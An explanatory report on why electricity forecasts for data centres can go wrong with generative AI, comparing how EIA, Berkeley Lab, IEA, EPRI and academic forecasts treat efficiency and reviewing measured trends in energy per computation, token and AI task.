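# Why conventional electricity forecasts go wrong for generative AI: fixed-efficiency assumptions and how energy use scales with model size

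## What goes into a forecast of data-centre electricity use?

Data centres are buildings, or rooms inside buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) estimate in *Data Centre Energy Use* that they used about 300 to 380 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2023, based on a review of more than 100 publications and the published accounts of 60 large operators. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centres used 4.7 per cent of all electricity in the United States in 2024. Their *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* is the latest in a series from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research laboratory. Data centres' share of US electricity is rising, largely because of generative AI, which is software that produces text, code or pictures on request.

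Grid planners have to forecast data-centre electricity demand years ahead. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and the average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to the energy consultant Stephen Bessasparis in *Why data center growth forecasts are essential* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Each forecast assumes, explicitly or not, how much electricity a given amount of computing will need. In AI that amount changes quickly and unevenly, so a forecast that treats it as fixed can be badly wrong.

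### Watts, watt-hours and the machines that use them

A watt measures the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and a watt-hour is the amount a one-watt device uses in an hour. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill, and a trillion make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit used for countries and whole industries. Engineers measure the energy used for a single AI answer in joules, and 3,600 joules make one watt-hour.

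Power, the rate of electricity use, is easy to confuse with energy, the amount used, because developers describe data centres by their power capacity while forecasters mostly want energy. Some of the largest sites need more than 100 megawatts (million watts), which Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, compare to the needs of around 80,000 American households. A 100-megawatt site running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 0.88 TWh. Real sites use much less. Smith and colleagues estimate that the average draw is about half of what the grid connection could supply, though they say this figure is poorly documented. On that basis, their central forecast of 649 TWh for American data centres in 2030 implies 148 gigawatts (billion watts) of grid connections, twice the 74 gigawatts needed if every site drew full power all year.

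A data centre's computing equipment consists of servers, storage drives and network devices. Most of the remaining electricity goes on cooling, with some for power conversion, backup and lighting. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total energy used by the facility divided by the energy used by the computing equipment, so a PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity went to the computing equipment. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) is a Berkeley Lab study whose approach later studies followed. For 2014, it used a PUE of 1.2 for "hyperscale" sites, the warehouse-sized facilities of companies such as Google and Amazon. It used 2.5 for small server rooms in ordinary offices, where cooling and power supply use more electricity than the computers do.

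Servers used for AI also contain accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic that AI needs, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An AI language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and "model size" means the number of parameters. It processes and generates text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. Training builds the model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests.

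Utilisation, a server's average computing load over the year as a share of its maximum, differs a lot between training and inference. A training run can keep thousands of accelerators busy around the clock. Demand for inference varies with users' habits, so an operator needs enough servers for the busiest hour, and many of them sit idle overnight. Smith and colleagues assume 80 per cent utilisation for training and 20 per cent for inference by 2030, relying mostly on industry experts because hardly anyone publishes measurements.

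### Three ways to forecast

Extrapolation is the simplest method. The forecaster takes a recent total and projects it forward using a past growth rate or the growth of some related quantity. Bessasparis describes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how this failed in the Pacific Northwest. Electricity demand there had grown 7 per cent a year for two decades, and forecasters around 1970 assumed this growth would continue. The Washington Public Power System started five nuclear plants to meet the expected demand, but the energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend. The utility completed one plant and in 1983 announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion in bonds.

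Forecasts of data-centre electricity use have usually been based on internet traffic. Forecasters divide a known electricity total by the gigabytes moved, assume that energy per gigabyte will fall by a certain percentage each year, and multiply by expected traffic. Mytton and Ashtine, in *Sources of data center energy estimates*, examined 258 estimates from 46 publications and found that most extrapolations work roughly like this. They also found that a much-cited 2015 forecast by Andrae and Edler capped efficiency gains at 5 per cent a year from 2022 without explaining the figure. Its highest scenario had data centres using some 8,000 TWh in 2030, more than twenty times what they used in 2023. Traffic is also an imprecise guide to energy use. When data volumes jumped during the pandemic, telecoms operators such as Telefónica saw no matching rise in the energy their networks used.

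Kamiya and Coroamă graded the studies they reviewed from "low" to "very high". The global studies they graded low were all extrapolations, with estimates of data-centre electricity use in 2023 ranging from 480 to 2,000 TWh. Estimates in the better-rated studies ranged from 190 to 560 TWh. The grades are the two researchers' own judgement and take the method into account, so it is unsurprising that one method was rated lowest. Their tally of company accounts is a fairer check, and its range of 300 to 380 TWh is below all the low-rated estimates.

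A stock model estimates electricity use from the number of machines installed. The modeller buys shipment data from a market-research firm, adds each year's new servers to the installed base, subtracts those that have reached the end of an assumed life, and multiplies the remainder by an estimate of power per machine. Researchers usually call this "bottom-up". The method is laborious and the shipment data are proprietary (43 per cent of the publications that Mytton and Ashtine examined relied on the same firm, IDC), but it lets the user see why a total changed. Its horizon is short because chip orders are visible only six months to two years ahead, and after that the shipments must also be forecast.

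Other forecasters count projects. Anyone who wants to connect a large load applies to the local utility, which puts the application in a queue. Forecasters add up the projects in the queue or in announced construction plans, discount the total for projects that will never be built, and multiply by an expected load. For example, *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the US electricity research institute EPRI, uses capacity already running, under construction and announced to estimate that data centres will consume 9 to 17 per cent of US electricity in 2030.

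It is hard to know how much to discount the capacity that developers request, because they apply to several utilities at once and drop the slow ones, lose their financing, or build something smaller. When the utility AEP Ohio tightened its requirements for data-centre applicants in 2025, its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. At half load, the lost 17 gigawatts would have used about 74 TWh a year, more than Shehabi and colleagues estimated for all US data centres in 2014.

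### Two identities

Behind all of this lie two accounting identities, equations that are true by definition, so that a forecast can go wrong only through the numbers someone puts into them. The first belongs to the stock model:

**Electricity per year = installed machines × average power per machine × 8,760 hours × PUE**

Installed machines are those switched on, whether or not they are working. A server's rated power is the most that the manufacturer says it can draw. Its idle power is what it draws when on but not working, which is still a lot. Its average power is idle power plus utilisation times the difference between maximum and idle power.

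On the values of Shehabi and colleagues, the typical American server of 2010 had a maximum power of about 330 watts, an idle draw of 59 per cent of that, and a utilisation of 14 per cent. It therefore averaged around 214 watts, using about two-thirds of its maximum power to do a seventh of the work it was capable of. Over a year, with the 2010 average PUE of 1.89, that comes to some 3,500 kilowatt-hours.

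The second identity starts from what people ask the machines to do. For inference it reads:

**Electricity per year = tasks × tokens per task × energy per token × overhead**

A task is whatever the user wanted, such as an answer, a summary or a repaired program. Tokens per task counts all the text the model produces to complete it, including text the user never sees. Energy per token is the electricity used, in joules, divided by the tokens produced. Overhead covers the electricity left out of that measurement, which always includes cooling and the other facility loads in the PUE. If only a busy accelerator was measured, overhead must also cover the rest of the server and the machines kept idle for the evening peak. Training needs a separate term.

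To take invented round numbers, a billion tasks a day at 500 tokens each, with one joule per token and an overhead factor of 1.2, would use about 0.06 TWh a year. If each task were ten times longer, the total would be ten times larger, even with no new users.

Both equations describe the same electricity, but they respond differently when technology changes. Suppose new software lets a server produce twice as many tokens at the same wattage. The terms in the first equation stay the same. In the second, energy per token halves, and the total falls unless people respond by requesting at least twice as many tokens. The first equation has no term for useful work. That makes it easier to add up last year's consumption but harder to forecast, because the work each machine can do helps determine how many machines companies will buy. A few modellers do account for useful work. *Total Energy Model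 4.0*, from 4E TCP, an intergovernmental programme on efficient equipment, starts from computing capacity and measured server efficiency instead of equipment sales.

### The fixed-efficiency assumption

The fixed-efficiency assumption is that energy per unit of computing, or per task, will either stay constant (the strong form) or keep changing at its past rate (the weak form). Forecasting methods differ in what they hold fixed.

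In an extrapolation, the fixed-efficiency assumption holds constant the energy used per gigabyte, or the yearly rate at which that figure falls. In a stock model, it fixes the PUE and the idle share and utilisation that determine average power per machine. It usually also fixes the work done per machine, which is not in the equation but affects the shipment forecast. In a project count, the assumption is implicit in each developer's estimate of how many megawatts a planned service will need. When electricity use is calculated as tasks × tokens per task × energy per token × overhead, the assumption holds the last three constant, so only the number of tasks can grow. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, criticises this approach, saying that until recently many public forecasts of AI's electricity use multiplied the energy of one query by growth in users.

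Shehabi and colleagues estimated how much electricity American data centres would have used if the industry had stopped its energy-saving efforts in 2010. They held server utilisation, the idle share of server power, the wattage of disk drives and network ports, and PUE at that year's levels, but let chips keep improving as normal. Electricity use in this scenario was 60 per cent above their estimate of actual use in 2014. For 2020 it was nearly 200 TWh, 170 per cent above their projection of 73 TWh. The difference added up to 620 TWh over the decade, most of it from servers and cooling.

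### The flat decade

That projection of 73 TWh for 2020 was barely higher than the same researchers' estimate of 70 TWh for 2014. Consumption had risen by nearly 90 per cent from 2000 to 2005, by 24 per cent from 2005 to 2010, and by only about 4 per cent from 2010 to 2014. Demand for computing had not slowed. In 2016 Hölzle, Google's head of infrastructure, wrote in *Data centers get fit on efficiency* that the company was getting more than 3.5 times as much computing from the same amount of electricity as it had five years earlier.

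The world total followed a similar pattern. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that it rose 6 per cent, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018. Over the same years, the number of compute instances (separate applications or virtual machines running on the world's servers) grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Instances vary in how much calculation they do, so their number is a rough measure of computing. Storage capacity and traffic grew even faster.

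Koomey (2020) lists the offsetting efficiency gains in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, his summary of a paper he co-wrote. The average number of servers per workload fell by a factor of five, server energy intensity by a factor of four, and PUE by a quarter. Energy per compute instance fell by about 20 per cent a year.

Three changes caused most of this. Manufacturers made better servers and drives. Operators adopted virtualisation, software that lets one physical server run many applications as if each had its own machine. Companies moved their work from their own server rooms to large cloud facilities.

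Consolidation saved so much electricity because servers draw substantial power even when idle. Raising that 2010 server's utilisation from 14 per cent to 50, the level that Shehabi and colleagues expected of hyperscale sites by 2020, lets it do 3.6 times the work for about 23 per cent more power. Moving it from a server room with a PUE of 2.5 to a site at 1.2 then roughly halves the electricity used.

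The weak form of the assumption worked well for forecasters because efficiency gains came steadily and roughly cancelled growth in demand. Projecting last year's total plus a little was about right. The 2016 projection did little more than that. It assumed that server shipments would grow 3 per cent a year, maximum power per server would stay constant and PUE would improve slowly. Smith and colleagues later estimated 2017 use at roughly 60 to 80 TWh, which supports the projection.

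Forecasts that assumed the wrong rate of efficiency improvement were far off. If energy use per instance had fallen by 5 per cent a year from 2010 instead of 20, the world's data centres would have used about 840 TWh in 2018, four times the estimate. Both figures assume steady improvement and differ only in the annual rate, which compounds.

The plateau in data-centre electricity use is less certain than is often assumed. Mytton, in *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, notes that the two credible global figures for 2020 were 196 and 400 TWh, and attributes the gap mainly to cryptocurrency mining and to how much work had moved to the cloud. In its 2024 report, Berkeley Lab revised its US figure for 2014 from 70 TWh to 58. The same report shows that the flat period has ended, with US consumption at 176 TWh by 2023 and AI servers behind much of the growth.

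Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that demand from AI might outrun the savings. Some of those savings can happen only once, such as those from moving a company's servers to the cloud, and Mytton observes that the big AI developers started out in hyperscale facilities. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for American sites running AI equipment in 2024. If cooling and power systems at those sites used no electricity, total consumption there would fall by about an eighth.

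## Which current forecasts hold efficiency fixed, and at what point?

Forecasters in 2026 fix efficiency at different points in the calculation. Some fix the watts a server draws, some the power a given amount of silicon needs, and some the megawatts of a planned site. One group of academics uses a yearly percentage. The choice determines which changes in technology can make a forecast wrong.

### Power per server

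The *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, runs to 2050, much further than most forecasts of data-centre demand. In every case, EIA assumes that both the number of AI servers and the power each one draws will grow exponentially until 2040, and that buyers will keep moving to servers with more GPUs.

According to EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the agency took the number of servers and their power draw from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report and used a 2018 survey of commercial buildings to distribute them across regions and building types. Berkeley Lab's projections stopped at 2028, and EIA extends the trend for another two decades. The newest GPU servers in the Berkeley Lab report used Nvidia's H100 generation, which Nvidia has since replaced.

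The cases diverge after 2040. In the main case, which EIA calls the Counterfactual Baseline, growth slows from exponential to linear, and better efficiency cuts the average power draw of servers by 10 per cent every three years. In the High Electricity Demand case, the stock of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050, and computing efficiency improves only at its historical rate. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers will use 446 TWh in 2050 in the baseline and 818 TWh in the high case, excluding cooling.

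Cutting power draw per server by 10 per cent every three years lowers it by about 30 per cent over the 2040s. Without those cuts, the draw in 2050 would be 42 per cent higher, and EIA assumes that AI servers in the high case draw 40 per cent more than in the baseline. This efficiency assumption can therefore explain the whole gap in power per AI server. Efficiency here means only fewer watts per server.

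The published figures are inconsistent, as a table in EIA's description of its cases lists 800 and 1,440 TWh for the same two quantities. The lower pair is more believable because EIA also reports that consumption grows to 8.5 and 15.7 times its 2018 level. With the lower pair, those multiples imply about 52 TWh in 2018. With the higher pair, they imply more than 90 TWh for servers alone, which exceeds the 60 to 80 TWh that all American data centres used around 2017.

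The high case's figures are also hard to reconcile. It has 68 million AI servers in 2050, against 18 million in the baseline, and each draws 40 per cent more power, yet total server electricity is only 83 per cent higher. Since both cases have about the same number of conventional servers, that is possible only if an AI server uses less electricity than a conventional one. The two cases are best read as rough growth paths, and EIA warns against treating its baseline as the most likely case.

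Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab make the opposite assumption about power draw. In their June 2026 stock model, the rated power of a new four-GPU server rises until 2026 and then stays constant to 2030, though one passage allows a slight further rise for memory. Servers built around custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, follow the same pattern. The four-GPU design matters most because the researchers expect it to hold all of the most advanced GPUs by 2030, up from 55 per cent in 2024.

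They also assume that an idle AI server always draws 20 per cent of its rated power. This figure comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, though some industry experts told the researchers that the true share could be as high as 50 per cent. PUE at sites with AI equipment falls only from 1.145 in 2024 to 1.136 in 2030, because the researchers saw no reason in their cooling simulations to expect a large change. AI servers account for 55 per cent of the 649 TWh in their central forecast for 2030, so the improvement in PUE lowers that forecast by about 3 TWh.

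The number and use of machines change over time in the Berkeley Lab model. Accelerator shipments rise from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. Training's share of the power used by AI servers falls from about 35 per cent to 20 per cent, which lowers average utilisation because inference servers spend more time idle. The sensitivity scenarios vary shipments, the working life of accelerators, and the idle power and utilisation of inference servers, but not PUE or the rated power of a server.

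### What the chip factories can make

Berkeley Lab holds power draw fixed because factories cannot make enough dies, the pieces of silicon that carry an accelerator's circuits, to meet demand. Analysts at IDC, the market-research firm that supplies the shipment data, told Smith and colleagues that they count future high-end GPUs as equivalents of Nvidia's current B300 chip, based on the number and size of the dies. A future chip with twice as much silicon counts as two B300s.

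This lets a forecaster estimate the total amount of silicon without knowing how Nvidia will divide it into products. Because power draw rises with die size, the electricity estimate should also be about right. Nvidia has already published specifications for its next series, Rubin, but Smith and colleagues still convert those chips into B300s.

Part of the disagreement with EIA therefore comes from what each model counts. EIA counts servers, so a bigger server raises its figure for watts per machine. Berkeley Lab's model represents the extra silicon as more B300s.

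Smith and colleagues hold fixed the power drawn by a given area of silicon, based on advice from IDC. If a new generation of chips drew more power per unit area, real consumption would exceed the forecast. If the B300's successor produced three times as many tokens from the same silicon at the same power, the forecast for 2030 would still be 649 TWh. Leaving the forecast unchanged would be correct as long as buyers took every chip the factories could make and kept the chips as busy as before.

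The International Energy Agency (IEA) also builds its global forecast on shipments. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) projects that data-centre consumption will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA expects accelerator shipments in 2030 to be 2.2 times those of 2025, in line with projections from the market-research firm Omdia, and operators to be adding about 20 gigawatts of servers with accelerators each year by then.

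The supply limit the IEA stresses most is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that current production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, which is close to what the IEA's central case assumes.

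The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) describes a model that takes utilisation and other operating characteristics from the scientific literature and market data. The agency says its projections include substantial improvements in efficiency. In a model of this kind, an improvement can lower projected electricity use only by reducing the number of machines or the electricity each one uses.

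The High Efficiency Case in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* comes closest to testing the fixed-efficiency assumption directly. It keeps demand for AI and other digital services the same as in the central case but assumes that software, hardware and buildings improve faster. This cuts consumption in 2035 by a little over 15 per cent, to about 970 TWh. The IEA also estimates that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If the modellers had applied that rate to a fixed number of tasks, the electricity used for those tasks would have fallen almost to zero within a few years. The case therefore tests the effect of somewhat better equipment and software, but not of the much larger changes in energy per task.

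### Megawatts per site

EPRI counts projects state by state, and its low, medium and high scenarios differ in how much capacity the United States will have by 2030. Counting projects requires no assumption about which chips they will use.

Efficiency hardly affects the capacity figure. If more efficient chips become available after a developer has secured 100 megawatts, the developer has a strong incentive to fill the site with them, so the site does more work with the same power. The developer made the fixed-efficiency assumption when first requesting 100 megawatts.

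To get from capacity to consumption, a forecaster also needs a load factor, the average draw as a share of the maximum. One Berkeley Lab scenario has the same number of machines and the same 148 gigawatts of grid connections as the central forecast, but its inference servers draw more power when idle and spend more of their time working. This raises the average load on those connections from 50 per cent to 60, and consumption in 2030 from 649 TWh to 782, an increase of about a fifth.

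### An efficiency gain of 1 to 3 per cent

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, criticise conventional forecasters for assuming a fairly stable relationship between computing, hardware efficiency and electricity use. They argue that this assumption fails for generative AI because its energy demand "scales super-linearly with model size", meaning that doubling a model's size more than doubles the energy. They cite no measurement for this.

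Their own forecast covers six companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple). They gathered company reports, policy documents and news articles, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini use these sources to project the characteristics of each data-centre site to 2030. They instructed the model to stay within patterns seen at large operators, including capacity growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year and efficiency gains of 1 to 3 per cent a year.

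Chen and colleagues do not specify what the 1 to 3 per cent applies to. The language model had to project the number of accelerators, their average power, their utilisation, their hours of use and the site's PUE, none of which measures computing per watt. If the percentage means computing per watt, it is too slow, at most a tenth of the roughly 30 to 40 per cent a year that the IEA gives for leading AI chips. If it means PUE, it is too fast for an efficient site, since a fall of 3 per cent a year would take a PUE of 1.145 below the minimum of 1 within five years.

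The equations Chen and colleagues use for their main totals include growth rates and each company's share of AI work, but not the efficiency figure. Existing consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, and electricity for new AI sites grows by 15, 25 or 35 per cent a year, depending on the scenario. The six companies used about 118 TWh in 2024. At 10 per cent growth a year, that becomes 209 TWh by 2030, which is most of the published total of 239 to 295 TWh.

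As a check, Chen and colleagues estimated the six companies' share of the IEA's global forecast and got 265 TWh, which is within their own range. The match does not support the efficiency figure or the claim about model size, because the IEA's forecast depends on neither.

### Where model size comes in

The table lists what the forecasters start from, what they fix and what they allow to change.

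| Forecast | Starts from | Holds fixed | Lets vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Berkeley Lab's 2024 figures for servers and their power | Past trend in power per server to 2040; in the high case, past trend in efficiency to 2050 | Number of AI servers; in the baseline, power per server after 2040 |
| Smith and colleagues | Shipment data from IDC and Omdia | Power per B300-equivalent, idle share, PUE (almost) | Shipments, server life, utilisation |
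| IEA | Shipment data from IDC and Omdia | Demand for services, in the High Efficiency Case | Shipments, and efficiency from case to case |
| EPRI | State-level data on sites | Power each site will need | How much capacity developers build |
| Chen and colleagues | Six companies' electricity use | 10 per cent yearly growth in existing use | Growth of new AI sites |

None of the five forecasts has a term for model size. Smith and colleagues publish their full equations, which have no variables for model parameters, tokens or tasks. Even 4E TCP's model, which starts from computing capacity, measures efficiency mainly with a standard server test whose result does not depend on the size of any AI model.

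In a stock model, larger AI models raise forecast consumption when someone buys more chips to run them and a market-research firm records or predicts the purchase. Larger models might also keep existing servers busier, but forecasters set utilisation by assumption. Suppose developers double the size of their models and each token takes twice as much accelerator time. If chip factories have spare capacity, operators order more chips, and the increase enters the forecast through shipment data. If the factories are already at full capacity, operators have to serve fewer tokens, charge more or go back to smaller models, and electricity use stays about the same.

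If energy use rises steeply with model size, that would therefore not make a forecast based on the stock of chips wrong while chips are scarce, because the same chips would produce fewer answers. It matters far more for forecasts that multiply tasks by tokens per task and energy per token, because an error in energy per token changes the total proportionally.

In a stock model, market analysts have to judge future computing needs. IDC's analysts work from manufacturers' production plans, chip and memory factory output, and sales revenue divided by an estimated average price. For years beyond existing orders, their projections must contain some judgement about how much computing AI companies will need and how much each chip will do. Readers of the final electricity forecast see only the number of chips, so they cannot check that judgement.

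### The case for counting machines

The argument for leaving model size out is that chip buyers have already taken it into account. A company such as Google bases its orders on how large its next models will be, how quickly its engineers are reducing the energy used per answer and how fast demand is growing. A forecaster who then reduced the total to allow for more efficient software would count the same improvement twice. Smith and colleagues use a narrower version of this argument. When they test a shorter working life for accelerators, they leave shipments unchanged because buyers' orders already reflect how long they expect the chips to last.

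The bottom-up method also has a good record. In their 2025 presentation, the IEA's modellers called it the best option of the past two decades, but said AI was making the gaps in its data "more yawning".

A forecast built up from tasks would currently miss most of the electricity data centres use, while one that counts machines includes all of it. The IEA gives the example of 10 billion AI queries a day, about as many as all internet searches worldwide. At a generous one watt-hour each, they would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1 per cent of what data centres used in 2025. The rest goes on ordinary computing and on AI work such as training, video generation and software agents, and AI companies do not publish how their capacity divides between these uses.

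Chip orders cover two years at most, and this defence weakens beyond that. IDC's server forecast ends in 2029, and Smith and colleagues had to extrapolate its growth rates to reach 2030. Competing companies can also all order more chips than they need. The electricity used by the surplus then depends on idle power and utilisation, which for inference servers are among the least certain numbers in the model.

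The chip shortage will eventually end, though the IEA expects the shortage of memory to continue until at least the end of 2027, and a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. Once supply catches up, purchases will depend on how much work companies want done and how much of it each chip can do. Stock models leave out both factors. EIA's projection runs more than twenty years past any order on a manufacturer's books, so most of it cannot reflect buyers' expectations.

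## How fast has the energy needed for a given AI task changed?

Once chip supply catches up with demand, forecasters will need to know how much AI work a joule of electricity can do and how quickly that is changing. Published rates of improvement range from about 30 per cent a year to more than thirtyfold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

Computations per joule is the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs for each joule of energy. Tokens per joule, for a given model, also depends on the software and how the operator runs the machines. Tasks per joule, for tasks done to a given standard, depends on all of these and on the quality of the model, since a small new model can often do what only a large one could a year or two earlier.

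Rates of improvement can also be given as computing per joule or as energy per computation, and the two are easy to mix up. A chip that does 40 per cent more computing per joule needs 29 per cent less energy for each computation, because 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.71. A tenfold increase in computing per joule cuts the energy for each computation by 90 per cent.

### Computations per joule

The IEA's estimate that leading AI chips become 30 to 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year is an average over the past decade. The agency says progress has been uneven and is gradually slowing, as chipmakers gain less from shrinking transistors. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the gain at the top of that range, enough to double efficiency about every two years. The IEA's figure uses Epoch AI's data, so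 the two sources do not independently confirm each other.

Google's chips offer a separate check. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares five generations of the company's training machines. Peak computing per watt rose 29-fold between 2017 and 2025, or about 53 per cent a year. That figure measures the newest chip, Ironwood, in 8-bit arithmetic and the 2017 chip in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise and takes more work. With both measured in 16-bit, the gain is about 15-fold, or 40 per cent a year. The rest of the gain saves energy only for models that work well with the less precise 8-bit numbers.

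Computing per watt improved unevenly, rising 6 per cent between the 2021 and 2023 generations and then 5.6-fold between 2023 and 2025. A forecaster extrapolating from the latest two generations in 2023 would have projected growth of 3 per cent a year, the top of the range that Chen and colleagues gave their language model.

These are also peak figures, which divide a chip's top speed by its rated power. For chips in use, Jouppi and colleagues report that Ironwood's operating emissions per computation are about 3.7 times lower than the 2023 chip's. They assume the same electricity supply for both chips, so energy per computation also fell about 3.7-fold, about two-thirds of the gain the specifications imply.

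GPUs use about 40 per cent of the power in leading AI data centres, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, networking, cooling and power conversion. If GPUs became 35 per cent more efficient and everything else used the same energy per computation as before, the site's energy per computation would fall by about 10 per cent.

### Tokens per joule

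Tokens per joule do not necessarily rise as fast as arithmetic per joule. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of that fetching often limits how fast text appears. Between 2017 and 2025, the memory bandwidth of Google's training chips (the data each can move per second) rose about tenfold, while their peak arithmetic speed rose a hundredfold. Their rated power also rose, so bandwidth per watt only tripled, growing about 15 per cent a year. The 29-fold figure therefore greatly overstates the gain for work limited by memory bandwidth.

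Over the past year the error has been in the opposite direction. A November 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, software that works through many steps by itself, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The analysis used an index that scores chips on arithmetic, memory and the links between chips, and newer chips are better at all three.

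Dividing one growth figure by the other gives 77 per cent more agent work per unit of arithmetic. If computations per joule rose by 35 per cent over the same year, hardware alone raised tokens per joule about 2.4-fold. This is a rough estimate for one type of work in one year, and better software would increase the gain. A longer series is hard to assemble because operators seldom publish tokens per joule.

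### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

The most detailed public figures for energy per task come from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy used by text prompts to Gemini, the company's AI assistant, on the servers that normally handle them. A prompt is one user request of any length.

The researchers identified every model behind the Gemini app, including the smaller ones that sort prompts and score answers, and the machines assigned to each. They measured power at the machines' power supplies, calculated the energy used over a day or longer, added the data centre's overhead and divided by the number of prompts. The median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules), about what a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds.

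| Where the energy went | Watt-hours per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host computers | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for peaks and failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The total leaves out model training, data storage, users' own devices and the network that carries prompts to the machines.

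Most earlier measurements counted only the energy used by busy accelerators. When Elsworth and colleagues did the same, and sampled only the most efficient tenth of data centres to imitate a well-run laboratory test, they got 0.10 watt-hours. A forecaster who starts from a figure like that has to multiply it by 2.4 to get the full total, which includes overhead.

Mixing the two kinds of figure can create a false trend. In 2023, the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 used around 3 watt-hours. Energy use per prompt appears to have fallen 12-fold in two years if that estimate is compared with Google's full total, and 30-fold if it is compared with the narrow figure.

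Google used the same method throughout its own measurements, which show the energy of the median prompt falling 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. That implies a starting point near 8 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Together these give a factor of about 32, so new chips would explain almost none of the fall. The IEA nevertheless credits it to model architecture and hardware.

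"Better models" covers several changes. Google uses mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. It stores numbers in shorter formats, which take less energy to move and multiply. It also trains small models, such as Gemini Flash, to imitate larger ones. A small model can answer more prompts at once without keeping users waiting.

To find Google's median energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average for each model and rank the models from lowest to highest. They report the average of the model that handled the middle prompt as the median.

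Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant uses a small model at 0.25 watt-hours a prompt and a large one at 5. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the median energy per prompt falls 20-fold, but total energy for the same number of prompts falls by only 17 per cent. Google does not publish each model's share of prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the factor of 23 came from prompts moving between models.

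The researchers chose the median because a small number of prompts use a lot of energy and raise the average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but a forecaster who multiplies it by the number of prompts will leave out most of the extra energy used by the heavy prompts. A forecast needs the average, which Google has not published.

The comparison behind the 33-fold fall also does not hold the length or quality of answers constant, so the fall is not strictly a gain in tasks per joule. Users in May 2025 may have been asking for different things than users a year earlier.

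### Tasks per joule

The IEA calls the tenfold yearly fall in energy per AI task unprecedented in the history of energy. The IEA's main evidence from real services is Google's measurement, so the two figures are not independent. The IEA also cites research by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Chips improving at 35 per cent a year would raise that to about 3.8-fold. The rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from how operators run finished models.

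A measurement on smaller machines comes closer to the IEA's figure. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) reports accuracy on test questions per unit of energy for models that people can run outside data centres. That ratio rose 18-fold in 16 months, or about ninefold a year. Better models contributed a factor of 3.0 and better chips a factor of 5.9, a very different split from Google's. The newer chips use much less energy because they draw less power and finish each answer sooner.

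A tenfold change per year is therefore plausible for 2024 and 2025, but the estimate rests on two short data series, one of which covers a single company. Neither is long enough to show whether the pace will last.

### Why price is not energy

Prices are much easier to track than energy because AI companies publish them. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise research at Epoch AI on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games. The researchers identified the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over the past three years. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

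Earlier estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found falls of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a second.

A 13-fold fall in price does not by itself show a tenfold fall in energy use, because the price of an answer also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. Roodman and Bye give an example of falling prices on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

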